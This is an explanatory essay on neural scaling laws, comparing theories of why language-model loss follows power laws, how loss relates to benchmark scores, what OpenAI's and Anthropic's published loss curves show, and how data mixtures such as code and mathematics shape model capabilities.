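Even estimating probabilities by counting produces a power law. Someone who estimates the bias of a coin from D tosses will typically be wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√D. The extra loss from a slightly wrong probability is proportional to the square of the error, so it shrinks as 1/D. Counting gives the same power law, with an exponent of 1, on any data with a fixed set of probabilities. This does not explain why the transformers improved more slowly. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes another way a power law can arise. In its model, a network has to cross barriers to reach better solutions, and high barriers are exponentially rare. If the time needed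 to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, the waiting times follow a power law.

Barkeshli and colleagues then made the sequences gradually more like language. They started with sequences from a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, then used text generated by very small transformers, and finally real web text. In every case, they trained a two-layer transformer on the sequences.

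| Training sequences | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on 8,192 points | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Every kind of data produced a power law, but the exponents varied with the kind of data. So power laws in the data are not necessary for a power law in the loss, but they may still determine how steep the curve is for real language. Barkeshli and colleagues also leave open the possibility that power laws develop inside the model during training, even when the data have none.

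### The same exponents for every text?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that today's language models all share the same exponents, and that the text affects only the coefficients in front of them. Their formula is:

L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

L₀ is the floor, m is the width of the network (how many numbers it uses to represent each token internally) and ℓ is its number of layers. They attribute the width term to superposition, which causes less interference in a wider network. The depth term arises because many layers do similar work, so adding layers averages out their errors.

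The data term comes from softmax, the function that converts a network's raw scores into probabilities. In a choice between two tokens, raising the probability of the right one from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about the same change in scores as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, but lowers the loss by only a sixth as much. Learning therefore slows as a model becomes confident. Liu and Gore argue that whenever the right predictions put most of the probability on a few tokens, this slowdown makes the remaining loss fall as the cube root of training time. Under such a law, progress is 16 times slower once the remaining loss has halved. Training time here means the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which is roughly proportional to the number of tokens if a model uses each token once.

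In this theory, using ten times as much data cuts the data term by 54 percent, whatever the text is about. Better text would have a smaller c_D, which would lower the whole curve without making it steeper. Liu and Gore also conclude that the number of training steps may limit pretraining more than the supply of text does. Once a corpus is large and varied enough, training on it again could lower the loss further.

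Some measured exponents are close to one-third. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in fits to four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37, and the refitted Chinchilla value is 0.37. Others are further off, including Qin and colleagues' 0.44 and the 0.41 for web text in the last table. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla results separately for each model size and got data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6. That range is too wide to confirm a universal exponent of one-third, but the fits are too sensitive to the choice of data points to rule it out. Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that still needs verification.

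Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 are much lower than one-third. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories apply to different periods of training. Early on, a model spreads its probability over many tokens, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, and the loss follows the cube-root law. The fitting method may also explain part of the gap. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines on logarithmic scales, apparently without subtracting the floor first, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that this omission can easily reduce an exponent by more than half.

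### Why the curve does not reveal its cause

If an experiment found a data exponent of exactly one-third, the result would agree equally well with three theories: Liu and Gore's (which attributes the power law to softmax), the quantization model if α were 0.5 (the rarity of skills), and Cagnetta and colleagues' if γ were two-thirds of β (the reach of context). All three would predict the same curve, so a scaling law can forecast the loss accurately for years without providing evidence for any particular mechanism.

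The quantization model also shows how forecasts can succeed while nobody knows which documents taught a network what. The loss curve depends on how frequent the skills are, but not on what they are. In the earlier example with a threshold of 100, the network has learned about 62 skills after 100,000 examples. If solving pencil problems is the 50th most common skill in the corpus and reading football tables is the 500th, the network can solve the problems but cannot read the tables. If the two skills trade places in a second corpus, the network learns to read the tables instead, and the loss curve is identical.

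The effect of a single document is even harder to see. The 50th skill appears in about 135 of the 100,000 examples. Removing any 35 of them would leave the skill intact. Removing one more would destroy it, but would raise the remaining loss by less than 1 percent. The skill also can't be traced to a particular example, because any 100 of the 135 would have been enough to teach it.

Real networks probably do not have such sharp thresholds. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually built up internal features, with little visible benefit at first, and then suddenly mastered the whole task. Examples from long before the jump had contributed to it. Michaud and colleagues also note that some skills may depend on others, in which case frequency alone would not determine the order of learning. But the basic argument does not depend on sharp thresholds or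 independent skills, because an average over very many predictions can fall smoothly and predictably even if its parts change at different times and for different reasons.

### Experiments that could separate the theories

The most direct test would be to train the same series of networks on several corpora of equal size that differ only in how rare the rare skills are. Under the quantization model, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 would reduce the data exponent from 0.29 to 0.17, whereas under Liu and Gore's account only the coefficient would change. The random walks do not settle this, because their next tokens are about equally likely and the cube-root law applies only to peaked predictions. Studies of real text in which the exponent changes with the data mixture are stronger evidence against a universal exponent.

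Researchers could test Cagnetta and colleagues' theory on much larger models, trained on trillions of tokens, by calculating the loss at each context length and checking whether the curves still line up after rescaling. By the team's measurements, a thousand times as much text should make the useful context 40 to 50 times longer. If the loss kept falling along the same power law after models had stopped benefiting from longer context, the theory would be wrong at that scale.

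Training on repeated text can help separate the effect of more training steps from the effect of more data. If the number of steps is what matters, several passes over a varied corpus should lower the loss nearly as much as fresh text. If a skill requires a certain number of different examples, extra passes cannot supply them. Experiments by Muennighoff and Qin and their colleagues partly support both explanations, since the first few repetitions help almost as much as new text and later ones help much less.

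To check whether skills are really discrete, Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models of each size from different random starting points and tracking the loss on individual tokens. If a token's loss, averaged over these runs, still drops abruptly at a certain size, the model is probably acquiring a distinct skill there. If the average declines gradually, the abrupt drops in single runs were noise.

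## Does a lower loss say which capabilities improve?

In theory, models trained on two different corpora can have the same loss curve but learn different skills. Experiments on real text also show that a lower loss alone is not enough to tell which abilities have improved. Which ones improve depends on the text the model learned from and on the training that followed.

### From the loss to a test score

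Getting from a pretraining loss to a benchmark score takes two steps. The first goes from the average penalty on ordinary text to the penalty on the test's right answers. The second goes from those penalties to the score, which is usually the share of questions the model gets right.

The second step can hide steady progress. Suppose that a multiple-choice version of the pencil problem includes the answers 28 and 36, the number of pencils before Maria gives any away. The marking program takes whichever option the model considers most probable. Four models of increasing size might do as follows:

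| Model | Probability of 28 | Penalty for 28 | Probability of 36 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Second | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Third | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Largest | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1 |

The penalty falls by 0.69 each time, but the score stays at zero and then jumps. The score also depends on the probability the model gives the wrong answer. If the largest model had given 36 a probability of 0.45, it would have failed with the same penalty for 28.

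Schaeffer and colleagues analysed this calculation in a 2024 paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They found that each step from the log-probability of the right answer to the final score weakens the correlation with the amount of computing. Forecasting a multiple-choice score requires predicting how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the right one.

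Tests that require a long answer to be exactly right also give a distorted measure of progress. If a model has a 0.6 probability of getting each token right, and its errors are independent, it will get a whole ten-token answer right 0.6 percent of the time. At 0.8 per token it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 0.95 it succeeds 60 percent of the time. An ability that seems to appear suddenly may therefore have been improving for a long time.

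### The same loss from different corpora

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied the first step, from the loss on ordinary text to the loss on the right answers. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and nine benchmarks of common sense, science and general knowledge. The two losses were related by a formula of this form:

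L_test = K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus can reach, one on the ordinary text and the other on the test. K and κ are fitted constants. When a model halves the gap between its loss and the lowest reachable loss on ordinary text, the corresponding gap on the test also halves if κ is 1, but shrinks by only 29 percent if κ is 0.5.

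The team then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models still followed the old curve. Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially. The corpora included C4, a web collection, and FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for their educational value. Even removing duplicates from one corpus, The Pile, shifted the curve slightly. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different network design, made little difference. Most changes of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, also had little effect. Model size, input length and optimizer settings had almost none.

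A model trained on C4 and one trained on FineWeb-Edu can predict the same web pages equally well but differ in how well they predict the answers to test questions. If both had been trained on the same corpus, equal losses would normally mean similar test results, even if one model were larger or had a different design.

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues found similar evidence in much larger models. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* examined OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same corpus. Perplexity predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks well, regardless of model size.

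Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with only about 420 million parameters and used public models for some comparisons, so they could not test every combination of corpus and model design. They also measured the loss on right answers, which can fall without any gain in the score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, their Mamba models never did better than guessing, yet their loss on the right answers fell along the expected curve.

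### Repeated and paraphrased text

Qin and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They trained models on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text, and all the runs fell close to the curve for fresh text once they converted the repeated and paraphrased tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones.

The two findings are compatible because the studies varied different things. Qin's team drew all its fresh text from the same mix of documents, and its curve relates the amount of text to the loss on held-out documents from that mix. Mayilvahanan's team changed the mix and compared the loss on one kind of text with the loss on another. If a developer extends one corpus by repeating it and a second corpus by paraphrasing it, each set of training runs could follow its own loss curve closely while the models acquire different abilities.

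The single curve also partly reflects the method, since Qin's team chose the conversion rates to fit the losses. It is still informative, because three constants for each strategy were enough to describe runs of many sizes, with typical errors of 2 to 4 percent. The team reports that improvements in loss carried over to benchmarks, but that doesn't show that repetition and paraphrasing improve the same ones. For example, rewriting a document as a list of questions might improve a model's question answering more than repeating the original would. Researchers could test this by taking two models with the same loss, one trained on repeated text and the other on paraphrases, and comparing their scores on each benchmark.

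### How many tasks improve predictably

Even with a fixed corpus, a lower loss can affect tasks very differently. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found that only 39 percent followed a regular trend, meaning that performance stayed close to a straight line when plotted against a suitable transformation of the loss. On the other tasks, performance worsened as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped abruptly or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely.

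The 39 percent figure applies to this set of tasks and models. Small models often score close to chance, which makes it hard to see a trend that larger models might reveal. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that a smooth loss curve guarantees smooth improvement in any particular ability.

Average performance over many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on each one. Gadre and colleagues used small models to predict the loss of much larger ones, and also predicted the larger models' average error over a set of tasks. But an average doesn't show which capabilities improved. A model that gains 15 points on arithmetic, stays level on history and loses 3 points on translation has the same average gain as one that gains 4 points on each.

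### OpenAI's loss curve

Developers of the strongest commercial models rarely publish their losses, but OpenAI's chief scientist made an exception in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, so developers should track how well their pretrained models predict text. He proposes that companies use this measure, along with others, to set common limits on how far they go until they can better understand and monitor their models.

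OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the models gave to the correct token was about 37, 40 and 47 percent.

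The capabilities changed far more than one would expect from those percentages. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. It bases this forecast on what happened as the loss fell in the past, since there is no formula for deriving particular abilities from a given loss.

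### Did pretraining speed up in 2026?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results. Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. METR has since estimated the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

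The break may have come from several delayed improvements arriving together. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have combined these improvements with computing power it had not yet been able to use well. gw treats this as the default explanation until a better one is found, but does not claim to know that it is right.

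If gw is right, the steep fall is partly catching up and should slow down. The total fall in METR's fitted lines from late 2022 to November 2026 averages roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate and a third of the later one. Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, partly supports both sides. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was almost flat. A delay at OpenAI could explain the sharp break in its trend, but not faster progress at Anthropic.

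The way OpenAI measured loss may also have affected the shape of its curve. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, each token carries more information on average, so the loss of an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. An uncorrected change could hide progress between the two models and make the later break look sharper. Mayilvahanan's team avoided the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens.

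METR also found no matching break in two indexes of general capability, its own and one by the research group Epoch AI. If a falling loss led directly to higher capability, both indexes should have risen faster. In a later note, METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how effectively they use extra output tokens to work through a problem. A model could get better at this, and so do better on benchmarks, with little change in its loss.

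### GPT-4o and o3

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's curve in a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. The figures below, from Kaplan's reply, show how much this can matter. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them next to AECI, Anthropic's combined score for general capability.

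| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's index gives o1 and o3 similar scores, and Epoch AI reports that the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. At that rate, a 22-point gain would take about 19 months. GPT-4.5's loss is lower than o3's by more than OpenAI's improvement in a typical year before 2026, but its capability score is 12 points lower.

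The same thing happened at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the gains. Epoch AI notes that, at the same time, developers began to use more computing on each answer and to let models write out long chains of reasoning. The loss does not reflect the benefit of such reasoning, because it measures how well a model predicts existing text one token at a time. The gains were also uneven, and progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no external tools.

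Kaplan has two further objections to using loss as a limit. A developer could raise the measured loss by changing the training recipe or the format of the test text, without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially more dangerous. He therefore wants developers to also track models' general capability after training, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

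### What moves the published curves

Neither company's curve isolates the effect of data. A developer may change the network's size and design, the training method, and the amount and choice of text from one model to the next. OpenAI's results are plotted against time, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see them plotted against the amount of computing used in training. That would help show how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods or data.

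OpenAI measured the loss on held-out code, so putting more code in the corpus could lower it while doing little for a model's knowledge of medicine. If Mayilvahanan's findings hold for much larger models, a change of corpus would also alter the relation between loss and ability. A future model could then reach a loss of 0.70 and have different strengths from a model with the same loss that was trained on today's corpus. To find out how much the data contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same network with the same method on an old corpus and a new one, then compare both the losses and the benchmark scores.

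## Do different kinds of data improve different capabilities?

Researchers have run comparisons of this kind on much smaller models. They keep the network and the number of tokens the same and change how much of the corpus comes from each domain (a kind of text, such as code, books or web pages). Code makes models better at programming, and mathematical text makes them better at mathematics. A domain's effect on abilities outside its own subject is much less clear, and researchers still disagree about whether code teaches models to reason.

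### Does code help with reasoning?

Code made up 4.5 percent of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17 percent for Llama 3, although neither was mainly a programming model. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of including code by training 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens that were 90 percent text scored 8.8 percent higher on reasoning tests in ordinary language than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone. A model trained on half code and half text throughout scored only 3.2 percent higher than the text-only model.

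The model that started on pure code did roughly 14 percent worse than the text-only model on factual questions. In a separate series of runs, programming scores rose steadily with the share of code, while reasoning and factual knowledge scores were highest at intermediate shares.

Later results are more mixed. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found that extra code improved arithmetic and tasks whose answers have a formal structure, but could harm purely linguistic and factual tasks. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares nine mixtures with 25 to 45 percent code. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday physical situations, fell clearly as the share of code rose (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77). Correlations on tests of social common sense were positive, between 0.24 and 0.51, but with only nine mixtures, correlations that small could easily be due to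 chance.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Aryabumi's. They sorted a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven domains and separated pure code (standalone programs without comments) from documents that mix code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They then ran ablations, which retrain the model with one part of the data removed. They removed the pure code in one ablation and the mathematics in another, and each time replaced the missing data with more of all the other data.

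| Domain included | Test | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Pure code | GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | +0.4% |
| Pure code | MATH (competition problems) | −22.6% |
| Pure code | HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | −2.4% |
| Mathematics | CodeForces (competitive programming) | +37.1% |
| Mathematics | CruxEval (working out what a program does) | −17.3% |
| Mathematics | HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | −2.9% |

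On average, including pure code lowered the mathematics scores by 14 percent. But these figures compare a domain with the data that replaced it. If code makes up 20 percent of a corpus and mathematics 8 percent, removing the code and increasing everything else in proportion raises mathematics to 10 percent. Some of the gain on hard problems from removing code may therefore come from the additional mathematics, so the experiment does not show that code damages mathematical ability.

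The two studies also defined "code" differently. Aryabumi and colleagues counted web formats such as Markdown and HTML as code, though these often contain ordinary prose, and their text-only corpus excluded everything from GitHub and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Zhao and colleagues included documents that combine code, language and mathematics in the training data for both of their models. They suggest that such documents produced much of the benefit that earlier studies credited to code.

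To test whether structure was what helped, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text, then used it to pick out the mathematics documents laid out most like code, with explicit steps and indentation. When they replaced part of the ordinary mathematics with these documents, keeping the total amount unchanged, scores rose by 23 percent on MATH and fell by 6 percent on GSM8K, while programming scores barely changed. The selected documents were also about five times as long as those in an ordinary mathematics collection, so length or difficulty might explain the gain as well as structure does.

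### A different exponent for every mixture

Training a new model for every question about data is expensive. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) instead studied 52 existing open models, with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, whose developers had published their data mixtures. They sorted all the training text into eight domains (books, code, encyclopedias, law, mathematics, questions and answers, science and web) and tested the models on 11 benchmarks.

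More than half of the models could not solve a single problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. For this and four other benchmarks, the team therefore measured how well a model predicted the correct answer. It then fitted an extended Chinchilla formula to each benchmark:

L = E + A/N^α + (B/D^β) · ∏ₖ (uₖD)^(−γₖuₖ)

The product over domains is new. In it, uₖ is the share of tokens from domain k, and γₖ is a fitted number for the effect of that domain on that benchmark. As the corpus grows, the data term shrinks with an exponent of β + Σ γₖuₖ, so a domain makes the loss fall faster if its γ is positive and more slowly if its γ is negative.

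The fitted γ was 0.47 for code and 1.34 for mathematics on HumanEval, and 0.59 and 1.44 on MBPP, another programming test. Mathematics therefore appears to help programming more per token than code does. Code can still contribute more in total if the corpus contains enough of it. In a corpus with 10 percent code and 2 percent mathematics, for example, code would add 0.047 to the HumanEval exponent and mathematics 0.027.

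Including the domains greatly improved the predictions for models left out of the fit. With only the numbers of parameters and tokens, the formula explained 41 percent of the variation on HumanEval (an R² of 0.41). Adding the domains raised this to 92 percent, and raised the figure for MBPP from 20 to 88 percent. Another version of the formula, which allowed pairs of domains to reinforce each other, gave code a strong positive interaction with both science and mathematics, but raised the median R² over all benchmarks only from 0.906 to 0.912.

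The team also fitted the ordinary formula separately to models trained on different versions of the same corpus. The data exponent on HumanEval was 0.45 with the full corpus and 0.18 without code. At those values, ten times as much text would shrink the data term by 65 percent and 34 percent, respectively.

Such a difference counts against Liu and Gore's proposal that the exponent is the same for every text, though not decisively. Their theory concerns the loss on general text, while HumanEval measures the loss on programming answers. The larger models in the collection also tended to train on more tokens, so the effects of model size and token count are hard to separate. Hamidieh and colleagues found that data exponents differing by a factor of ten could fit their collection almost equally well. The values of γ are more stable, because the data mixture is only weakly related to model size.

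### Why these are associations

Hamidieh and colleagues call their estimates associations because most of the 52 models differ in more than their data. The mixtures are also divided into eight domains, but two patterns account for 95 percent of the variation among them. One is the share of code, and the other is the share of books, science and law, which tend to rise and fall together. Mathematics never exceeds a few percent of a mixture, so its large γ depends on small differences in share. These estimates cannot show what would happen if a developer raised mathematics to 30 percent.

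As a partial check, the team trained new models on mixtures that the law predicted would be best and worst for three benchmarks, and on a mixture with equal shares of every domain. The figures are losses on the correct answers, in bits per byte.

| Model and benchmark | Predicted best | Equal shares | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters, HumanEval | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
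| 30 million parameters, GSM8K | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| 30 million parameters, IFEval | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| 150 million parameters, HumanEval | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| 150 million parameters, GSM8K | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| 150 million parameters, IFEval | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, by a wide margin on HumanEval. The law did less well when these mixtures were compared with equal shares. The smaller model did better with equal shares than with the "best" mixture on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and the larger model did better with the "worst" mixture than with equal shares on GSM8K. The check also changed many domains at once, so it supports the overall ranking of mixtures without confirming any single γ. Testing whether mathematics helps programming more than code does would require replacing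 one with the other and keeping everything else the same.

### Predicting the loss from the mixture

Data-mixture laws take a more controlled approach. Researchers train a set of small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that gives the loss on each domain from the shares of all the domains, and use it to predict mixtures they have not tried. One widely used form, by Ye and colleagues, is:

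Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼhⱼ)

Lᵢ is the loss on domain i, and hⱼ is domain j's share of the training data. The number tᵢⱼ measures how much domain j affects domain i, with more negative values meaning that domain j helps more.

As an example with invented constants, suppose a corpus contains only web text and mathematics. The loss on mathematics is 1.2 + exp(−3h_math − 0.5h_web), and the loss on web text is 2.2 + exp(−0.5h_math − 1.5h_web). Data from each domain lower the loss on the other domain a little and the loss on their own domain much more.

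| Share of mathematics | Loss on mathematics | Loss on web text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.81 | 2.42 | 2.11 |
| 25% | 1.52 | 2.49 | 2.01 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 2.57 | 1.97 |
| 75% | 1.29 | 2.67 | 1.98 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 2.81 | 2.03 |

Raising the share of mathematics from zero to 25 percent lowers the loss on mathematics by 0.28, while raising it from 75 to 100 percent lowers it by only 0.04. Each quarter of web text removed raises the loss on web text by more than the one before. The average of the two losses is lowest at about 55 percent mathematics. If web text matters four times as much to the developer, the best share of mathematics drops to about 15 percent. No mixture is best for every purpose, and Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* that mixtures also transfer poorly between models and between collections of data.

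### Competition for capacity

In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) account for the shape of these curves by extending the quantization model, in which a network learns separate skills from the most common to the rarest. They assume that all domains share the same basic skills, such as grammar, and that each also has its own rare ones. The network has too little capacity to learn every rare skill, so training favours those that lower its average loss the most.

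For example, a network with room for 100 rare skills might be trained on two equally difficult domains, web text and mathematics. If the remaining loss on each domain is inversely proportional to the number of its skills that the network has learned, the best division of that room is proportional to the square roots of the domains' shares of the data. With 80 percent web text and 20 percent mathematics, the network learns about 67 web skills and 33 mathematical ones. With equal shares, it learns 50 of each. Moving to equal shares lowers the remaining loss on mathematics by a third and raises that on web text by a third, even though nothing in the mathematics contradicts the web text.

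The best training mixture is often quite different from the mixture of text that developers want the model to predict. Competition alone would make the two identical, and Dai and Zheng attribute the difference to noise. A network learns a skill only approximately from a few examples, which adds a term A/(hD)^a to the loss on a domain, where hD is the number of tokens from that domain. Extra examples reduce the noise more in domains that are hard to learn, so these domains should get a larger share than their importance alone would justify.

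Dai and Zheng tested the theory on 64 models with a billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains. Its predictions for unseen mixtures were off by 1.5 percent on average, compared with 2.2 percent for the best earlier law, and the theory needed 85 fitted constants instead of 595. This is good evidence that competition and noise are useful approximations. However, the theory doesn't allow for the rare skills of one domain helping another, and Hamidieh's positive interactions between code and mathematics would require that. Dai and Zheng argue that overlapping skills respond less to changes in the mixture, and on artificial data their law stayed accurate with up to 40 percent overlap.

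In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) trained small, medium and large models on the same mix of mathematics and factual knowledge to look for signs of competition during training. Going from the small model to the large one lowered the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, and the loss on knowledge 4.3 times as much. They conclude that larger models divide their capacity differently, but this follows only if the two domains have similar exponents, since different exponents could also produce different ratios. A law based on this idea, fitted to models of up to 7 billion parameters, still gave good mixtures for a model with 55 billion.

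### Reasoning data in pretraining

Some developers now add worked solutions to pretraining instead of saving them all for post-training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, tested how much of this material to include. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, mixing mathematical web pages with MathLake, a collection of worked problems, in eleven proportions. They then measured the models' loss on correct solutions to GSM8K problems.

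| Share of worked problems | Passes over the collection | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10% | about 4 | 1.613 |
| 20% | about 7 | 1.608 |
| 50% | about 18 | 1.768 |
| 80% | about 29 | 2.148 |
| 100% | about 36 | 7.513 |

A small share of worked problems helped a good deal, but making them half of the training data worked no better than including almost none. But the collection contained only 277 million tokens, so a larger share also meant more repetition. The model trained only on worked problems reached a very low training loss while its loss on GSM8K kept rising, which suggests that it was memorising. With a larger collection, the best share might have been well above 20 percent.

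Sedova, Seto and colleagues studied this kind of repetition in more than 2,000 training runs for *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). When they mixed a scarce kind of text with plenty of fresh text, the model could benefit from 15 to 20 passes over the scarce part, far more than the four that developers usually allow for a whole corpus. With 50 million tokens of German in a mostly English corpus, the best share of German was 9.5 percent for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9 percent for one with 539 million. The larger model trained on more tokens, so both shares correspond to about 20 passes. The best share of a domain can therefore depend more on how much of its text exists than on how useful that text is.

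Huang and colleagues also varied when models saw the worked problems, while keeping the total amount the same. Some models began with web pages only. The loss was 1.744 when the problems were mixed in from the start, 1.771 when they were delayed by 40 percent of training, and 2.411 when they were delayed by 80 percent. In the last case, the model saw only worked problems at the end. The result doesn't support saving all the reasoning data for last, but it also doesn't refute the usual practice of midtraining, which uses a varied mixture and much larger models.

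In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues separated knowing facts from combining them. Their artificial world had 64 objects and 8 relations, and a one-layer transformer had to follow several relations in a row. It saw every fact on its own but only some of the facts inside chains of reasoning. A mixture of single facts and chains worked better than either alone, and longer chains generally called for more single facts. They attribute this to long chains using up the training budget, leaving less for covering all the facts. For the pencil problem, this would mean that a model needs plain multiplication facts as well as worked solutions, and more of those facts if the solutions are long.

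### Warming up with abstract data

Text can be useful for training even if it isn't about any topic. *Procedural Pretraining* describes experiments with sequences generated by simple programs, such as lists to sort or brackets to balance. In one experiment, a two-layer transformer had to find a value among 30 labelled items. It was right about 10 percent of the time without any earlier training, and 98 percent of the time when it had first trained on balanced brackets.

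Shuffling the tokens in each sequence removed the benefit entirely, so the benefit depended on their order. Different programs also helped with different skills. Brackets were best for finding items, while a simple rule for updating rows of ones and zeros was best for adding numbers written backwards.

The effect carried over to ordinary text. After a warm-up on about 2 million procedural tokens, a small model needed 55 percent of its original web text to reach the same loss, or 67 percent of the original data for documented code. Mathematics needed a longer warm-up of about 10 million tokens and 86 percent of the original data. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters also benefited, but none were trained on more than about 10 billion tokens, and the advantage could shrink over the trillions used for large models. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares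 abstract data before, during and after language training and finds that early exposure improves reasoning that combines several facts.

This may help reconcile the studies of code. Aryabumi's model gained most when it trained on code first and then text, which would make sense if code partly serves as a warm-up. Once a model has learned the general structure, more code might mainly displace data on other subjects, as in Zhao's experiment. No one has tested this directly, for example by checking whether code still improves reasoning in a model that has already had a procedural warm-up.

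### What a domain label hides

Documents in the same domain can affect a model in different ways. If the code in a corpus were half programs and half notebooks, and one half raised a mathematics score by 4 points while the other lowered it by 4, an ablation of all the code would show no effect. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that code doesn't affect mathematical ability. In a corpus with a different balance of programs and notebooks, code could clearly raise or lower the score.

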